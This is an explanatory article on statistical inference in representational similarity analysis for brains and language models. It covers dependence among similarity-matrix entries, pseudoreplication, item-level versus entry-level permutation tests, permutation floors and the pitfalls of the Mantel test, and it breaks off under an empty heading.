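# Representational geometry with few independent items: what permutation tests can and cannot show

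## Similarity matrices, items and independence

Representational geometry is the study of which things produce similar internal responses in a brain or an artificial neural network, and which produce very different ones. It comes from psychology and neuroscience, and researchers now also apply it to language models, the networks that generate text. They present a set of words, pictures or concepts, record the response to each, and measure the distance between each pair of responses. Forty words yield 780 distances and a hundred yield 4,950, but the distances depend on one another, so an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

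### From activations to a matrix of distances

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units. When the network processes an input, such as a word in a sentence, each unit produces a number called its activation. The list of activations in a layer is the input's activation vector at that layer. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain region in the same way. Each neuron is one axis of a space, and each pattern of activity is a point in that space. If two inputs produce points that are close together, the region barely distinguishes them.

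There are several ways to measure the distance between two vectors. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences across units. The correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. This distance does not depend on the overall level of activity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists both, along with the Mahalanobis distance, which first rescales the space to even out the noise.

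A constructed network with two units is enough to show the procedure. It receives four items. An item is one independently chosen thing whose representation the researcher measures.

| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 1 |
| dog | 4 | 4 |
| hammer | 8 | 1 |
| saw | 8 | 4 |

Cat and saw differ by 4 on the first unit and by 3 on the second, so their Euclidean distance is √(16 + 9) = 5. The same calculation for every pair gives the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM:

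| | cat | dog | hammer | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| hammer | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| saw | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The table is symmetric, and its diagonal only compares each item with itself, which leaves six informative entries. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network separates animals from tools. A second RDM can express this, with 0 for two items of the same kind and 1 for two items of different kinds. In the order cat–dog, cat–hammer, cat–saw, dog–hammer, dog–saw, hammer–saw, the measured distances are 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3 and the predicted distances are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Their correlation is 0.87.

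This comparison of RDMs is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* because the units of a computer model have no known counterparts among an animal's neurons, and the neurons of one animal have none in another. Researchers can compare distances without matching individual units, because both RDMs have the same items along their edges. They can therefore compare a monkey with a human, or a small language model with a large one. Nili and colleagues generally prefer a rank correlation to the Pearson correlation used above, since a hypothesis often predicts only the order of the distances. A match shows only that the responses are arranged similarly, not whether later processing uses that arrangement. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation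 in neuroscience*, count such use among the things that bear on a claim of representation.

### One item, many entries

Each of n items pairs with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so the RDM has n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries. Four items give 6 entries and twelve give 66. In the best-known early example, *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues showed the same 92 pictures of objects to two monkeys and four people. They recorded 674 single neurons in the monkeys with electrodes and scanned the people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. Each species' RDM had 92 × 91 / 2 = 4,186 entries, and the two sets of entries correlated at 0.49.

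Each picture contributes to 91 of the 4,186 entries, and anything peculiar about the picture, or about the response to it, affects all 91, so the entries are not separate observations of agreement. The four-item example shows how much one item can matter. "Saw" is also the past tense of "see". If the network processed it as a verb, and its activations were 0 and 1 instead of 8 and 4, its distances to cat, dog and hammer would change from 5, 4 and 3 to 4, 5 and 8. The other three items would be unchanged, but three of the six entries would be different, and the correlation with the animals-and-tools hypothesis would fall from 0.87 to −0.30.

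(The revised example also shows why analysts leave out the diagonal. If one correlates the two square tables whole, zeros included, the −0.30 turns into +0.35, because both tables have zeros in the same places whatever the network does. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* demonstrates by simulation that diagonal values can produce convincing correlations between entirely unrelated data sets.)

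The 92 pictures included a case similar to the ambiguous saw. For each picture, Kriegeskorte and colleagues correlated its 91 distances in the monkeys with its 91 distances in the people. Agreement was lowest for an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only two pictures that the human participants had described as ambiguous. Together, these two pictures are involved in 181 entries of each distance matrix.

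How far wrong one goes by ignoring all this can be worked out in a simple model. Let the distance between items i and j be

d(i,j) = m + u(i) + u(j) + e(i,j),

where m is a general average, u(i) is the oddness of item i, which pushes it away from everything else, and e(i,j) is whatever belongs to that pair alone. Let the u's have variance s² and the e's variance t², all of them independent. The average of all the entries then has variance

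4s²/n + 2t²/(n(n − 1)).

An analyst who treats the entries as independent observations will instead expect a variance of (4s² + 2t²)/(n(n − 1)). This formula makes both terms shrink with the number of entries, but the first should shrink only with the number of items. If s² and t² are equal and there are 92 items, the true variance is 61 times what the analyst expects. The standard error, which is how much an estimate would typically vary if the study were repeated with a fresh sample, is 7.8 times as large as expected. With four items, it would be only 1.5 times as large. The error gets worse with more items because the number of entries grows faster than the number of items.

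The same error distorts tests of significance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, meaning that there is no relationship. The textbook formula for a correlation's p-value uses the number of independent observations. For a correlation of 0.05, it gives about 0.001 with 4,186 observations, which most journals would regard as strong evidence, and about 0.64 with 92. Neither calculation is a proper test of an RDM, for which researchers usually shuffle the item labels, but the difference shows how much the p-value depends on the number of observations assumed.

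Small subsets of items show the problem from the other side. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found no significant match between the species within human faces, within animal faces or within animal bodies. Each of these subsets had 66 pairs, which sounds like a reasonable amount of data, but only 12 pictures, and they cautioned that their power, the chance of detecting a real effect, was reduced there. (The correlations in these subsets were also smaller than the significant ones elsewhere, so low power need not be the whole explanation.)

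Statisticians have found ways to partly correct for the dependence. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) includes measures of agreement between RDMs that compensate for the correlations among distances. These measures make better use of a study's items but do not increase their number.

### A sample of items, or all of them

Whether new items would matter depends on the research question. If a researcher asks how a language model arranges the seven days of the week, those days are the complete set, and there are no others to test. But thirty emotion words are only a sample if the question is how the model arranges emotions. Other words would have given a different RDM, and a claim about emotions in general has to allow for that.

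The bootstrap is one way to allow for it. The analyst draws items at random from those in the study, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then recomputes the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. Nili and colleagues describe this as simulating repeated sampling from a population of stimuli, meaning a typically very large set of possible stimuli from which those in the experiment could be a random draw. There is no such population for the days of the week, so redrawing them would simulate an experiment that nobody could run.

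Psychologists who study language met this distinction long ago. Suppose an experimenter times fifty people as they read twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and they read the nouns faster. The usual analysis tested whether the difference would hold up with fifty other people, but not with forty other words, even though the conclusion was about nouns and verbs in general. In statistical terms, the analysis treated people as a random effect, a sample from something larger, and words as a fixed effect, a set of interest in itself. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say his critique profoundly affected how researchers analyzed such experiments over the following decades, though they also correct misconceptions about it.

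The fallacy can greatly increase the rate of false positives. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect to compare how often different tests gave a false positive. Tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among words, could in extreme cases exceed the intended rate by a factor of at least ten, which at the usual 5 percent would mean a false positive in at least half of all experiments. In 2012, Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument to social psychology, where the stimuli may be photographs of faces or short descriptions of people, and recommended treating the stimuli as a sample too. They called the problem "pervasive but largely ignored" in their subtitle, which is reproduced in Psychological Statistics' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

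Researchers rarely draw their items at random. They pick words that are common, clear and spread over the range of interest, so formal sampling theory does not strictly apply, and a bootstrap over these items gives at best a rough idea of the uncertainty. But hand-picking the items does not make a fixed-effect analysis any more suitable for a general claim. A researcher who prefers not to treat the thirty emotion words as a sample can still report what holds for those thirty words, but this result does not support a claim about emotions in general.

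### Repeated measurements of the same item

Language models make it easy to measure the same item repeatedly. A researcher can place the word "hammer" in 500 different sentences, or prompts, and obtain 500 activation vectors. Their average locates "hammer" far more precisely than any single vector would, but it doesn't help locate "chisel", and the sample still contains only one tool. Counting such repeated measurements as independent observations is called pseudoreplication, a term from ecology.

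Suppose a study averages some quantity over n items with k prompts for each, where s² is now the variance between items and t² the variance between prompts for the same item. The variance of the average is s²/n + t²/(nk), so more prompts reduce only the second term. If both variances equal 1, ten items with a hundred prompts each give a standard error of 0.318, and infinitely many prompts would reduce it only to 0.316. Forty items with one prompt each give 0.224, from 40 measurements instead of 1,000. An analyst who treated the 1,000 measurements in the ten-item design as independent would report a standard error of 0.045.

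A study of language models can collect thousands of answers from only a few prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) invokes the fixed-effect fallacy to criticize the common practice in prompting research of treating one output as typical of a prompt. The researchers asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, in ten different wordings, and collected 100 answers from each model to each wording, for a total of 12,000. The wording accounted for 36.43 percent of the variance in the originality of the answers (95 percent confidence interval 35.82 to 37.14 percent).

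That interval is very narrow for a study of ten wordings because the bootstrap resampled answers within each combination of model and wording, keeping the models and wordings fixed. It therefore describes how the figure might vary if the same models answered the same ten prompts again, which is what the point about single outputs requires. The uncertainty about wordings in general is much larger. If the ten were random draws from a normally distributed population of wordings, the variance in that population could plausibly be anything from half to three times the variance among the ten, and more answers to the same prompts would barely narrow that range. The 12,000 answers provide no evidence about objects other than plastic bottles.

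The independent unit, the level at which a study sampled its observations separately, need not be the item. Nili and colleagues point out that a test across people could work with as few as four stimuli, because the people supply the independent observations; their toolbox asks for at least 12 people. A study of one language model has no such group. It has a large number of entries, often a larger number of prompts, and a model with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A larger model usually has more units in each layer, which makes each item's vector longer but adds no vectors to compare. The question for any such study is whether its conclusions are limited by the number of entries, prompts, parameters or items, of which there are usually far fewer.

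## How permutation tests on similarity matrices are built

In "cell-level permutation test", "cell" can mean a single number in an RDM, which is the distance between one pair of items. It can also mean one combination of conditions in an experiment, such as one concept in one format, for which the researcher may have thousands of prompts. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and text representations, uses the word in a third sense, for a pair of network layers. Shuffling the numbers in an RDM treats hundreds of distances as independent, whereas shuffling conditions may leave only eight averages to permute. The terms "RDM entry" and "design cell" are clearer.

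In any permutation test, the analyst shuffles the labels that connect the data to the hypothesis, recomputes the result, and does this many times. The shuffled results show what to expect if there is no connection. If r of R random shuffles give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (r + 1)/(R + 1).

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. Without it, an analyst who drew 1,000 shuffles and found no shuffled result as large as the real one would report a p-value of 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

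### What to shuffle

An entry-level test of a hypothesis about an RDM has three steps:

1. Correlate the entries of the measured RDM with those of the hypothesis RDM, counting each pair of items once and leaving out the diagonal.
2. Put the entries of one RDM in random order and correlate again.
3. Repeat step 2 R times and compute p.

In the four-item network of cat, dog, hammer and saw, the animals-and-tools hypothesis predicted a distance of 0 for two of the six pairs and 1 for the others. There are 15 ways to place two zeros among six entries, few enough for the analyst to check them all instead of drawing at random. The p-value is the proportion of the 15 arrangements, including the original, that fit at least as well as the original. Only the original puts both zeros on the two shortest distances, so p = 1/15, or 0.067.

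An item-level test differs only in step 2. The analyst puts the items of one RDM in random order, and each item's row and column move with it. If dog and hammer trade places, all of dog's distances go where hammer's were. Four items can be split into two pairs in only three ways. Pairing cat with dog gives the original correlation of 0.87, pairing cat with hammer gives 0, and pairing cat with saw gives −0.87. The p-value is therefore 1/3, five times as large as before.

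The statistician Nathan Mantel published this test in 1967, long before RSA, to look for signs of contagion in disease records. Gail (1999), in *Some of Nathan Mantel's Contributions to Epidemiology*, describes the reasoning. Cases of a contagious disease that are close in space should also tend to be close in time. Mantel multiplied closeness in space by closeness in time for each pair of cases and added up the products. He then kept each case's location fixed and permuted the dates of onset, which for n cases gives n! rearrangements (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and noted that a random sample of these would be enough. Each date kept its relation to all the other dates, just as a row and column of an RDM stay together. Mantel used a sum rather than a correlation, but the two give the same p-value because shuffling the items changes neither the mean nor the spread of the entries.

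A design-cell test suits experiments with many prompts per condition. Suppose a researcher writes eight scenarios, four threatening and four harmless, and phrases each in 40 ways. For every prompt, the researcher measures how far a language model's activations lie along a direction that might represent fear. The test then runs as follows:

1. Average the 40 values for each scenario, which leaves eight numbers.
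2. Subtract the mean of the four harmless averages from the mean of the four threatening ones.
3. Assign the labels "threatening" and "harmless" to the eight averages at random, four of each, and recompute the difference.
4. Repeat step 3 R times and compute p.

Shuffling the 320 prompts one by one would be pseudoreplication. The choice of unit can change whether a result is significant. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) compares the internal states behind three types of hallucination (false output from a language model), using 15 prompts per type, each with many tokens (pieces of text). Tokens within a prompt resemble one another, so the main analysis averages them. Over 20 runs, two of the paper's measures were highly significant in most runs when tested across tokens, but in at most one run when tested across prompts. The token-level results were significant because each token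 was counted as if it were a separate prompt. There may still be real differences between the types, since 15 prompts per group give limited power, as the paper acknowledges.

The right unit to shuffle depends on the claim. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, measured how differently 20 language editions of Wikipedia describe the same concept. Each concept contributes a distance for every one of the 190 language pairs in which both editions have a usable article. Because the claim was about kinds of concept, Chen treated the concepts, not the language pairs, as the independent units. The test pooled 30 religious concepts with 30 neutral ones, such as chemical elements and colors, and shuffled the labels among all 60 concepts 10,000 times. Descriptions of religious concepts differed more than those of neutral ones (p = 0.007 after correction for testing four domains).

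### Exchangeability

A shuffle is valid if the labels are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, which means that swapping them would leave the joint probability distribution of the data unchanged. Suppose a hypothesis divides eight items into two groups of four, which can be done in 35 ways. If the hypothesis is false and the items are exchangeable, each division is equally likely to fit the data best, so the researcher's division has a 1 in 35 chance of doing so. A p-value of 1/35 is exactly this probability, and calculating it doesn't require normally distributed data or a large sample.

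Items that a researcher draws independently from the same population are exchangeable, but the entries of their RDM are not. The pairs cat–dog and cat–hammer share an item, while cat–dog and hammer–saw do not, and an entry-level shuffle doesn't preserve this distinction. It can even produce a table that no set of items could have. When the network processed "saw" as a verb, the six distances were 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 8. An entry-level shuffle may assign 3, 4 and 8 to the three pairs among cat, dog and hammer, but no three points can have those distances, because the direct route between two points can't be longer than the route through the third. An item-level shuffle always yields a possible table because it only relabels the items in the original.

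Several recent papers choose the item-level test for this reason. *Beyond Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, calls it "a severe violation" to treat pairwise distances as independent when each stimulus belongs to N − 1 pairs. It permutes the rows and columns of the hypothesis RDM together 1,000 times. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of permutation 10,000 times, with neurons as the items. They described each neuron in a monkey's visual cortex by the images that most excited it, and compared the resulting neuron-by-neuron similarity matrices across brain activity, image models and language models. They note that the joint permutation preserves a matrix's internal geometric structure.

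Exchangeability can fail for items too. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares networks that process pictures of words. Two such networks might agree merely because long words look different from short ones, so the paper shuffles labels only among words of equal length. In biology, the items may be cells from a few donors. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that cells from different donors are not automatically exchangeable, and that a valid scheme may have to permute donor labels instead of cell labels.

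A significant result is also evidence only against exchangeability, which can fail for reasons other than the one the researcher has in mind. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) gives the example of measurements taken in sequence, which can have no correlation between neighbors and still not be exchangeable because they depend on one another in some other way. An ordinary permutation test of the correlation may then reject too often, and a rejection doesn't imply that the correlation differs from zero.

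### The smallest possible p-value

Every permutation test has a permutation floor, a p-value below which it cannot go however strong the effect. If the test uses every possible relabeling, the floor is 1 divided by the number of distinct relabelings, or higher if several always give the same test statistic. For six items in two groups of three, there are 20 ways to choose the first group, but a category hypothesis only predicts which items belong together, so swapping the two groups changes nothing. That leaves 10 distinct relabelings and a floor of 0.10, so the test has zero power at the usual 5 percent threshold.

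The similarity matrix for the same six items has 15 distinct off-diagonal entries, six within groups and nine between them. There are 5,005 ways to choose which six entries count as "within", so the smallest p-value the entry-level test can give is 1/5,005, or about 0.0002.

| Items | Groups | Distinct item relabelings | Item-level floor | Distinct entry shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 15 |
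| 6 | 3 and 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 5,005 |
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 | 30,421,755 |
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 | about 3.2 trillion |

The extra shuffles do not provide extra evidence. Suppose a network places six words in two tight clusters of three for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis, such as spelling. A researcher who divides the words into threes without knowing anything about the network has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the same clusters. If that happens, the item-level test will give a p-value of 0.10, which is correct, and the entry-level test will give 0.0002. With eight items in two clusters of four, the chance is 1 in 35, and the entry-level test will give about 0.00000003.

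Drawing more random shuffles does not lower the minimum p-value either. Six items have 720 possible orders, but each of the 10 divisions appears 72 times among them. About 100 of 999 random shuffles will therefore reproduce the original division, so the p-value will be about 0.10 at best. With eight items the test can reach significance at 5 percent, but only if the hypothesized division fits better than all 34 alternatives, because ranking second gives a p-value of 2/35, or 0.057.

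*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a permutation test with a high minimum p-value. The paper ranks the three distances among three layers, labeled S, M and R, on many occasions and tests whether some order is unusually common. Three labels can be arranged in only six ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1667, as the paper notes. The p-values it obtained were 0.3333, 1 and 0.6667. It retained 27 observations from one month and 106 from another, but more observations of the same three layers would not lower the minimum.

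The floor also depends on how much the hypothesis distinguishes between items. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) matches six specialized models to six brain regions, one region per model. There are 720 possible assignments, so the floor is 1/720, or 0.0014. On a data set with 120 assignments, it is 1/120. With six items, the floor is 0.10 if the hypothesis specifies only that they form two equal groups, but 72 times lower if it specifies a partner for each. Cyclic orders, such as the days of the week, also have a higher floor because of their symmetry. A specific prediction is harder to satisfy by chance, but the researcher must have made it before seeing the data.

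For the eight threatening and harmless scenarios, swapping the groups reverses the sign of the difference between their means. All 70 ways to choose four scenarios out of eight are therefore distinct, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. If the researcher would have accepted a difference in either direction, every arrangement would tie with its mirror image, and the smallest possible p-value would be 2/70, or 0.029. These limits do not depend on the number of prompts per scenario or the size of the model. More prompts make each average more precise, which can help a real effect rank first among the 70 arrangements, but the p-value is then still 0.014. With 40 prompts per scenario, there are roughly 10⁹⁵ ways to divide the 320 prompts equally, so the smallest p-value an analyst could report by shuffling prompts would be limited in practice only by the number of shuffles they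 ran.

When there are too many relabelings to list, the number of random shuffles, R, sets the floor on the p-value at 1/(R + 1). *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of models that screen content, uses 200 shuffles, so its floor is 1/201. It says that a reported 0.005 means only that "no null draw reached the observed value" and is never an estimate of 0.005. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) gives the same warning about its floor of 1/5001. More shuffles could lower both floors but would take more computing time. With six items in two groups, the floor can be lowered only by adding items, because the number of possible relabelings sets it.

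(Some relabelings are of no use at all. *ParaGeo* (2026), which studies how speech varies apart from the words spoken, shuffles labels separately within each sentence, because applying one shuffle to every sentence would merely rename the classes.)

Shuffling something other than the items can avoid the floor on the p-value, but it changes the null hypothesis. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) studies activations in eight task conditions. For two of its measures, it shuffles the features of the activation vectors separately within each condition, which destroys any direction that the conditions have in common. There are enormously many such shuffles, and here a larger model does provide more, because its vectors are longer. A result that beats this null shows that the conditions share some consistent structure, but not that one particular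 division of the eight conditions is special among the 35 ways to split them into two equal groups. Testing that would require relabeling the conditions.

### How often the entry-level test errs

With dozens of items the item-level floor is no longer a problem, but the entry-level test can still go badly wrong. The model from the previous section,

d(i,j) = m + u(i) + u(j) + e(i,j),

makes it possible to estimate by how much. Suppose that two RDMs of the same n items both follow it and have nothing to do with each other. Let a be the share of the variance in the first RDM that comes from the item effects u, and b the share in the second. The correlation between the RDMs will be zero on average, and the question is how far it will stray from zero by chance.

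An RDM has n(n − 1)/2 entries and can therefore vary in that many independent ways. The general average m accounts for one of them, which drops out of a correlation. The item effects account for n − 1, since a shift common to all of them would only change m. This leaves n(n − 3)/2 for the pair effects e. The correlation between two unrelated patterns that can vary in k independent ways has a variance of about 1/k. The item effects of one RDM can correlate with those of the other, and so can the pair effects, but the least-squares item pattern in one has no overlap with the pair pattern in the other. Weighting each part by its share in both RDMs gives

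variance of r ≈ ab/(n − 1) + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n(n − 3)/2).

This formula gives the exact variance of r over all n! item relabelings if the analyst computes a and b from the two RDMs being compared. The four-item network provides a check. In each RDM, all items have the same total distance to the others, so a and b are 0 and the formula gives a variance of 1/2. The three correlations were 0.87, 0 and −0.87, and their squares average 1/2.

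Entry-level shuffles instead produce correlations with a variance of 1/(n(n − 1)/2 − 1), whatever a and b are. The table compares the two kinds of shuffle for a = b = 0.5 in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, assuming r is roughly normally distributed.

| Items | Entries | True standard deviation of r | Standard deviation in entry shuffles | Actual rate of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
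| 20 | 190 | 0.121 | 0.073 | 24% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.073 | 0.029 | 44% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 58% |

A one-sided test, which is common in RSA, would have an error rate of about 16 percent with 20 items and 32 percent with 100. These rates depend heavily on how much of the variance in each RDM comes from item effects. If that share were only a fifth, the two-sided rate for 100 items would be about 23 percent. A real item effect may be more complicated than a number added to each of that item's distances, so these rates are illustrations, not estimates for any particular study.

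Item effects of this size do seem to occur. Lad and colleagues studied 438 neurons in V1, an early area of the monkey's visual cortex. If all of them entered the matrices, each matrix had 95,703 entries, and 95 percent of entry-level shuffles would have given a correlation below about 0.005. When Lad and colleagues shuffled whole neurons, the 95th percentile was as high as 0.032, about six times that value. By the formula above, item effects with a share of about 40 percent in both matrices would produce this figure. In V4, a later visual area with 205 neurons, the 95th percentile was as high as 0.020, compared with 0.011 for entry-level shuffles, and a share of about 15 percent would explain the increase. A correlation of 0.02 in V1 could therefore be significant when entries are shuffled but not when whole neurons are. The correlations that Lad and colleagues report are much larger, such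 as 0.25 in V1 and 0.49 in V4 between responses to the original images and to images generated from verbal descriptions of each neuron, so their conclusions do not depend on which shuffle is used.

*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) used a model of the same form to compare how 81 languages arrange 196 basic concepts. The model covered all 3,240 pairs of languages and gave each language its own effect on the 80 pairs that include it. Within each language, the concepts form 19,110 pairs, which Wang, Qin and Liu state are not independent observations for a regression. To test whether languages agreed more than expected by chance, they shuffled the concept labels 2,000 times. In all 16 comparisons, the real differences between languages were smaller than in every shuffle.

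The discussion so far assumes that both RDMs contain item effects. A hypothesis with two equal groups has none, because each item has the same number of predicted zeros and ones, so b = 0 and the first term of the formula is zero. With 100 items and a = 0.5, the entry-level test would then be too cautious, giving false positives less than 1 percent of the time. In small balanced designs, the main problem is the small number of distinct relabelings. Unequal groups do create item effects. If a hypothesis separates three items from nine others, each of the three has nine predicted ones and each of the nine has only three, and item effects make up 51 percent of the variance in the hypothesis RDM. An item-level test handles both equal and unequal groups without requiring the analyst to know a or b.

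### Searching for the best layer

Researchers often compute an RDM for each of a language model's dozens of layers and report the layer that best fits the hypothesis. If 32 layers were independent, at least one would pass a 5 percent test by chance 81 percent of the time. Neighboring layers usually resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

To correct for the search, the analyst repeats it within each shuffle:

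1. Compute the correlation for every layer of the real data and note the highest.
2. Relabel the items once, use the same relabeling for every layer, and again note the highest correlation, whichever layer it comes from.
3. Repeat step 2 R times, and compare the highest real correlation with the highest shuffled ones.

Using the same relabeling for all layers preserves the resemblance between them, so the correction is no stricter than necessary. The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 32 layers, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0016, but even 12 items in two groups of six have only 462 relabelings, so their p-value can't go below 1/462, or about 0.0022. Taking the maximum across layers within each relabeling doesn't change the smallest possible p-value. Eight items in two groups of four can still reach 1/35, although the hypothesized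 division must now score higher in its best layer than every other division does in its own.

*Unread or Unenforced?* uses this method for a search over 64 combinations, measuring how well a direction in a model's activations separates two classes of prompts in each one. Each of the 200 shuffles permutes labels among prompts of similar length and keeps the highest of the 64 scores. There is only one test per condition, so the search needs no further correction.

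The same principle applies to any step that uses the labels. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) trains a classifier to predict from a language model's activations how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. The paper shuffles the training labels 1,000 times, giving all examples from one scenario the same relabeling, and retrains the classifier each time. If the real analysis chose the regularization strength by trying several values, the paper repeats that choice in every shuffle. In tests where the regularization strength was fixed in advance, the paper leaves the scaling of the activations unchanged, because the scaling does not use the labels. Chen recomputes the baseline of the Wikipedia study in every shuffle for a similar reason. The baseline for a pair of languages is the average distance for the neutral concepts, so it changes when different concepts are labeled "neutral",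 and holding it fixed would have biased the null distribution.

### Items that are related to one another

The Mantel test became popular in evolutionary biology and ecology, where the items are often places. A researcher may want to know whether populations at sites with different temperatures also differ genetically. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, showed that the test can fail badly on such data, even though it correctly permutes rows and columns together.

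They simulated two unrelated quantities that varied smoothly across a map, recorded both at 50 sites, and ran a Mantel test with 10,000 permutations on each data set. Without smoothness, the test worked well. With the strongest smoothness they tried, a test at the 5 percent level gave false positives 25 to 40 percent of the time, and up to 55 percent with 200 sites. They then tried a more realistic case, using the actual elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon and a simulated variable as smooth as infections with a parasitic worm in that area. The false positive rate was 27.5 percent.

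Nearby sites are not exchangeable with distant ones. Two neighboring sites have similar temperatures and similar genes even if temperature has no effect on genes, so small differences in one matrix tend to coincide with small differences in the other. Shuffling the sites separates neighbors, which removes the spatial smoothness of the shuffled variable as well as any link between the variables. The shuffled correlations therefore cluster too tightly around zero, and a chance correlation between two smooth variables looks extreme.

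The partial Mantel test, which biologists had hoped would solve this, adjusts for a third matrix of geographical distances. In the simulations it removed a simple linear trend across the map but did little about more irregular smoothness. Legendre and Fortin concluded in a 2010 review that permutation tests of distance matrices have correct error rates. Guillot and Rousset reply that the simulations behind this claim must have had either no smoothness or smoothness on too small a scale to matter, though they say the published details are sparse. Cushman and Landguth, also in 2010, reported that the partial test identified the right explanation in simulated landscapes. But they gave only average correlations, and an average can be close to zero even when far too many values are extreme. In the worst case that Guillot and Rousset simulated for the partial test, the average correlation was 0.005.

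Legendre and Fortin also advised restricting the Mantel test to hypotheses that can only be stated in terms of distances. Most RSA hypotheses would qualify, since RSA compares distances. But the restriction does little to prevent false positives, because they arise from how the items are related.

Guillot and Rousset describe two situations in which the test remains valid. In the first, at least one of the two variables has no such smoothness, and both follow the same statistical pattern everywhere on the map. In the second, the test is used only to check whether a variable has any spatial structure. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* comes close to the second. It correlates differences in neural response between locations on a screen with the physical distances between them, and shuffles the location labels 1,000 times. If the responses were unrelated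 to location, the labels would be exchangeable, however regularly the locations were arranged.

Words with related meanings are not independent items. Suppose the eight items of a balanced design are four pairs of near-synonyms, such as "hammer" and "mallet", with two pairs in each group. Any reasonable network will put synonyms close together, so a division that separates them has hardly any chance of fitting well. A test that shuffles individual items still counts all 35 ways of dividing them into two groups of four, and may give a p-value of 0.029. Only three of those divisions keep the synonyms together, and a random choice among the three would pick the best one a third of the time. The smallest justified p-value is therefore 0.33, the same as for four items. When pairs are this close, the analyst can shuffle whole pairs. In most word lists, however, items are related to varying degrees,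 and it is less obvious which ones should be shuffled together.

The languages may not be independent either. Chen also used Mantel tests to compare the pattern of differences between languages in one domain, such as religion, with the pattern in another. The 20 languages include close relatives, such as French, Spanish and Portuguese, which may have similar patterns in both domains. Subtracting the baseline for neutral concepts substantially reduced the effect of language families on the distances, which should lessen the problem. But the Mantel tests still treat French and Spanish as being as independent of each other as French and Korean.

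## Brain recordings: generalizing to new stimuli

An item-level permutation test can show that a brain region and a model arrange a set of pictures in similar ways. Neuroscientists more often want to know which of two models predicts the brain's RDM better, and whether that model would still predict better with other pictures. Shuffling the picture labels can't answer these questions, because it destroys both models' fit at once. Researchers need to estimate how much the difference between the models would vary if they repeated the experiment. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) developed a way to do this in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, and checked their estimates on simulated and resampled data where the true answer was known.

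### Why a t-test across subjects is not enough

Suppose 20 people look at the same 40 pictures in a scanner. For each person, the researcher correlates the brain RDM with the RDMs of models A and B and subtracts one correlation from the other. The researcher then usually runs a t-test, which compares the average of the 20 differences with its standard error, estimated from their spread.

This is the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy with pictures in place of words. If the 40 pictures happen to suit model A, A has the same advantage in every person, which raises the average difference without adding to the spread across people.

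As a constructed example, suppose the variance of the average difference has three sources. The choice of people contributes 1 unit, the choice of pictures 4, and measurement noise 1, including any quirk in how a particular person responds to a particular picture. The true variance is 6, but the spread among people reflects only 2 of those units. If the two models are equally good for pictures in general, a t-test at the 5 percent level will find a significant difference about 24 percent of the time. Quadrupling the number of people to 80 cuts the contributions of people and noise to a quarter but leaves that of the pictures at 4, so the false positive rate rises to 51 percent. With 320 people it is 73 percent.

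Schütt and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They generated two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then drew a smaller set of those stimuli for each simulated experiment. Every method that allowed only for variation among subjects gave too many false positives, and the rate grew with the number of subjects, reaching 60 percent with 40 subjects. Bootstrap tests that also allowed for the choice of stimuli kept the rate below 5 percent.

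The t-test is sound if the conclusion covers only the stimuli in the experiment. That is enough when the stimuli form a complete set, as in Schütt and colleagues' example of a study of finger movements that included all five fingers.

### Redrawing the items

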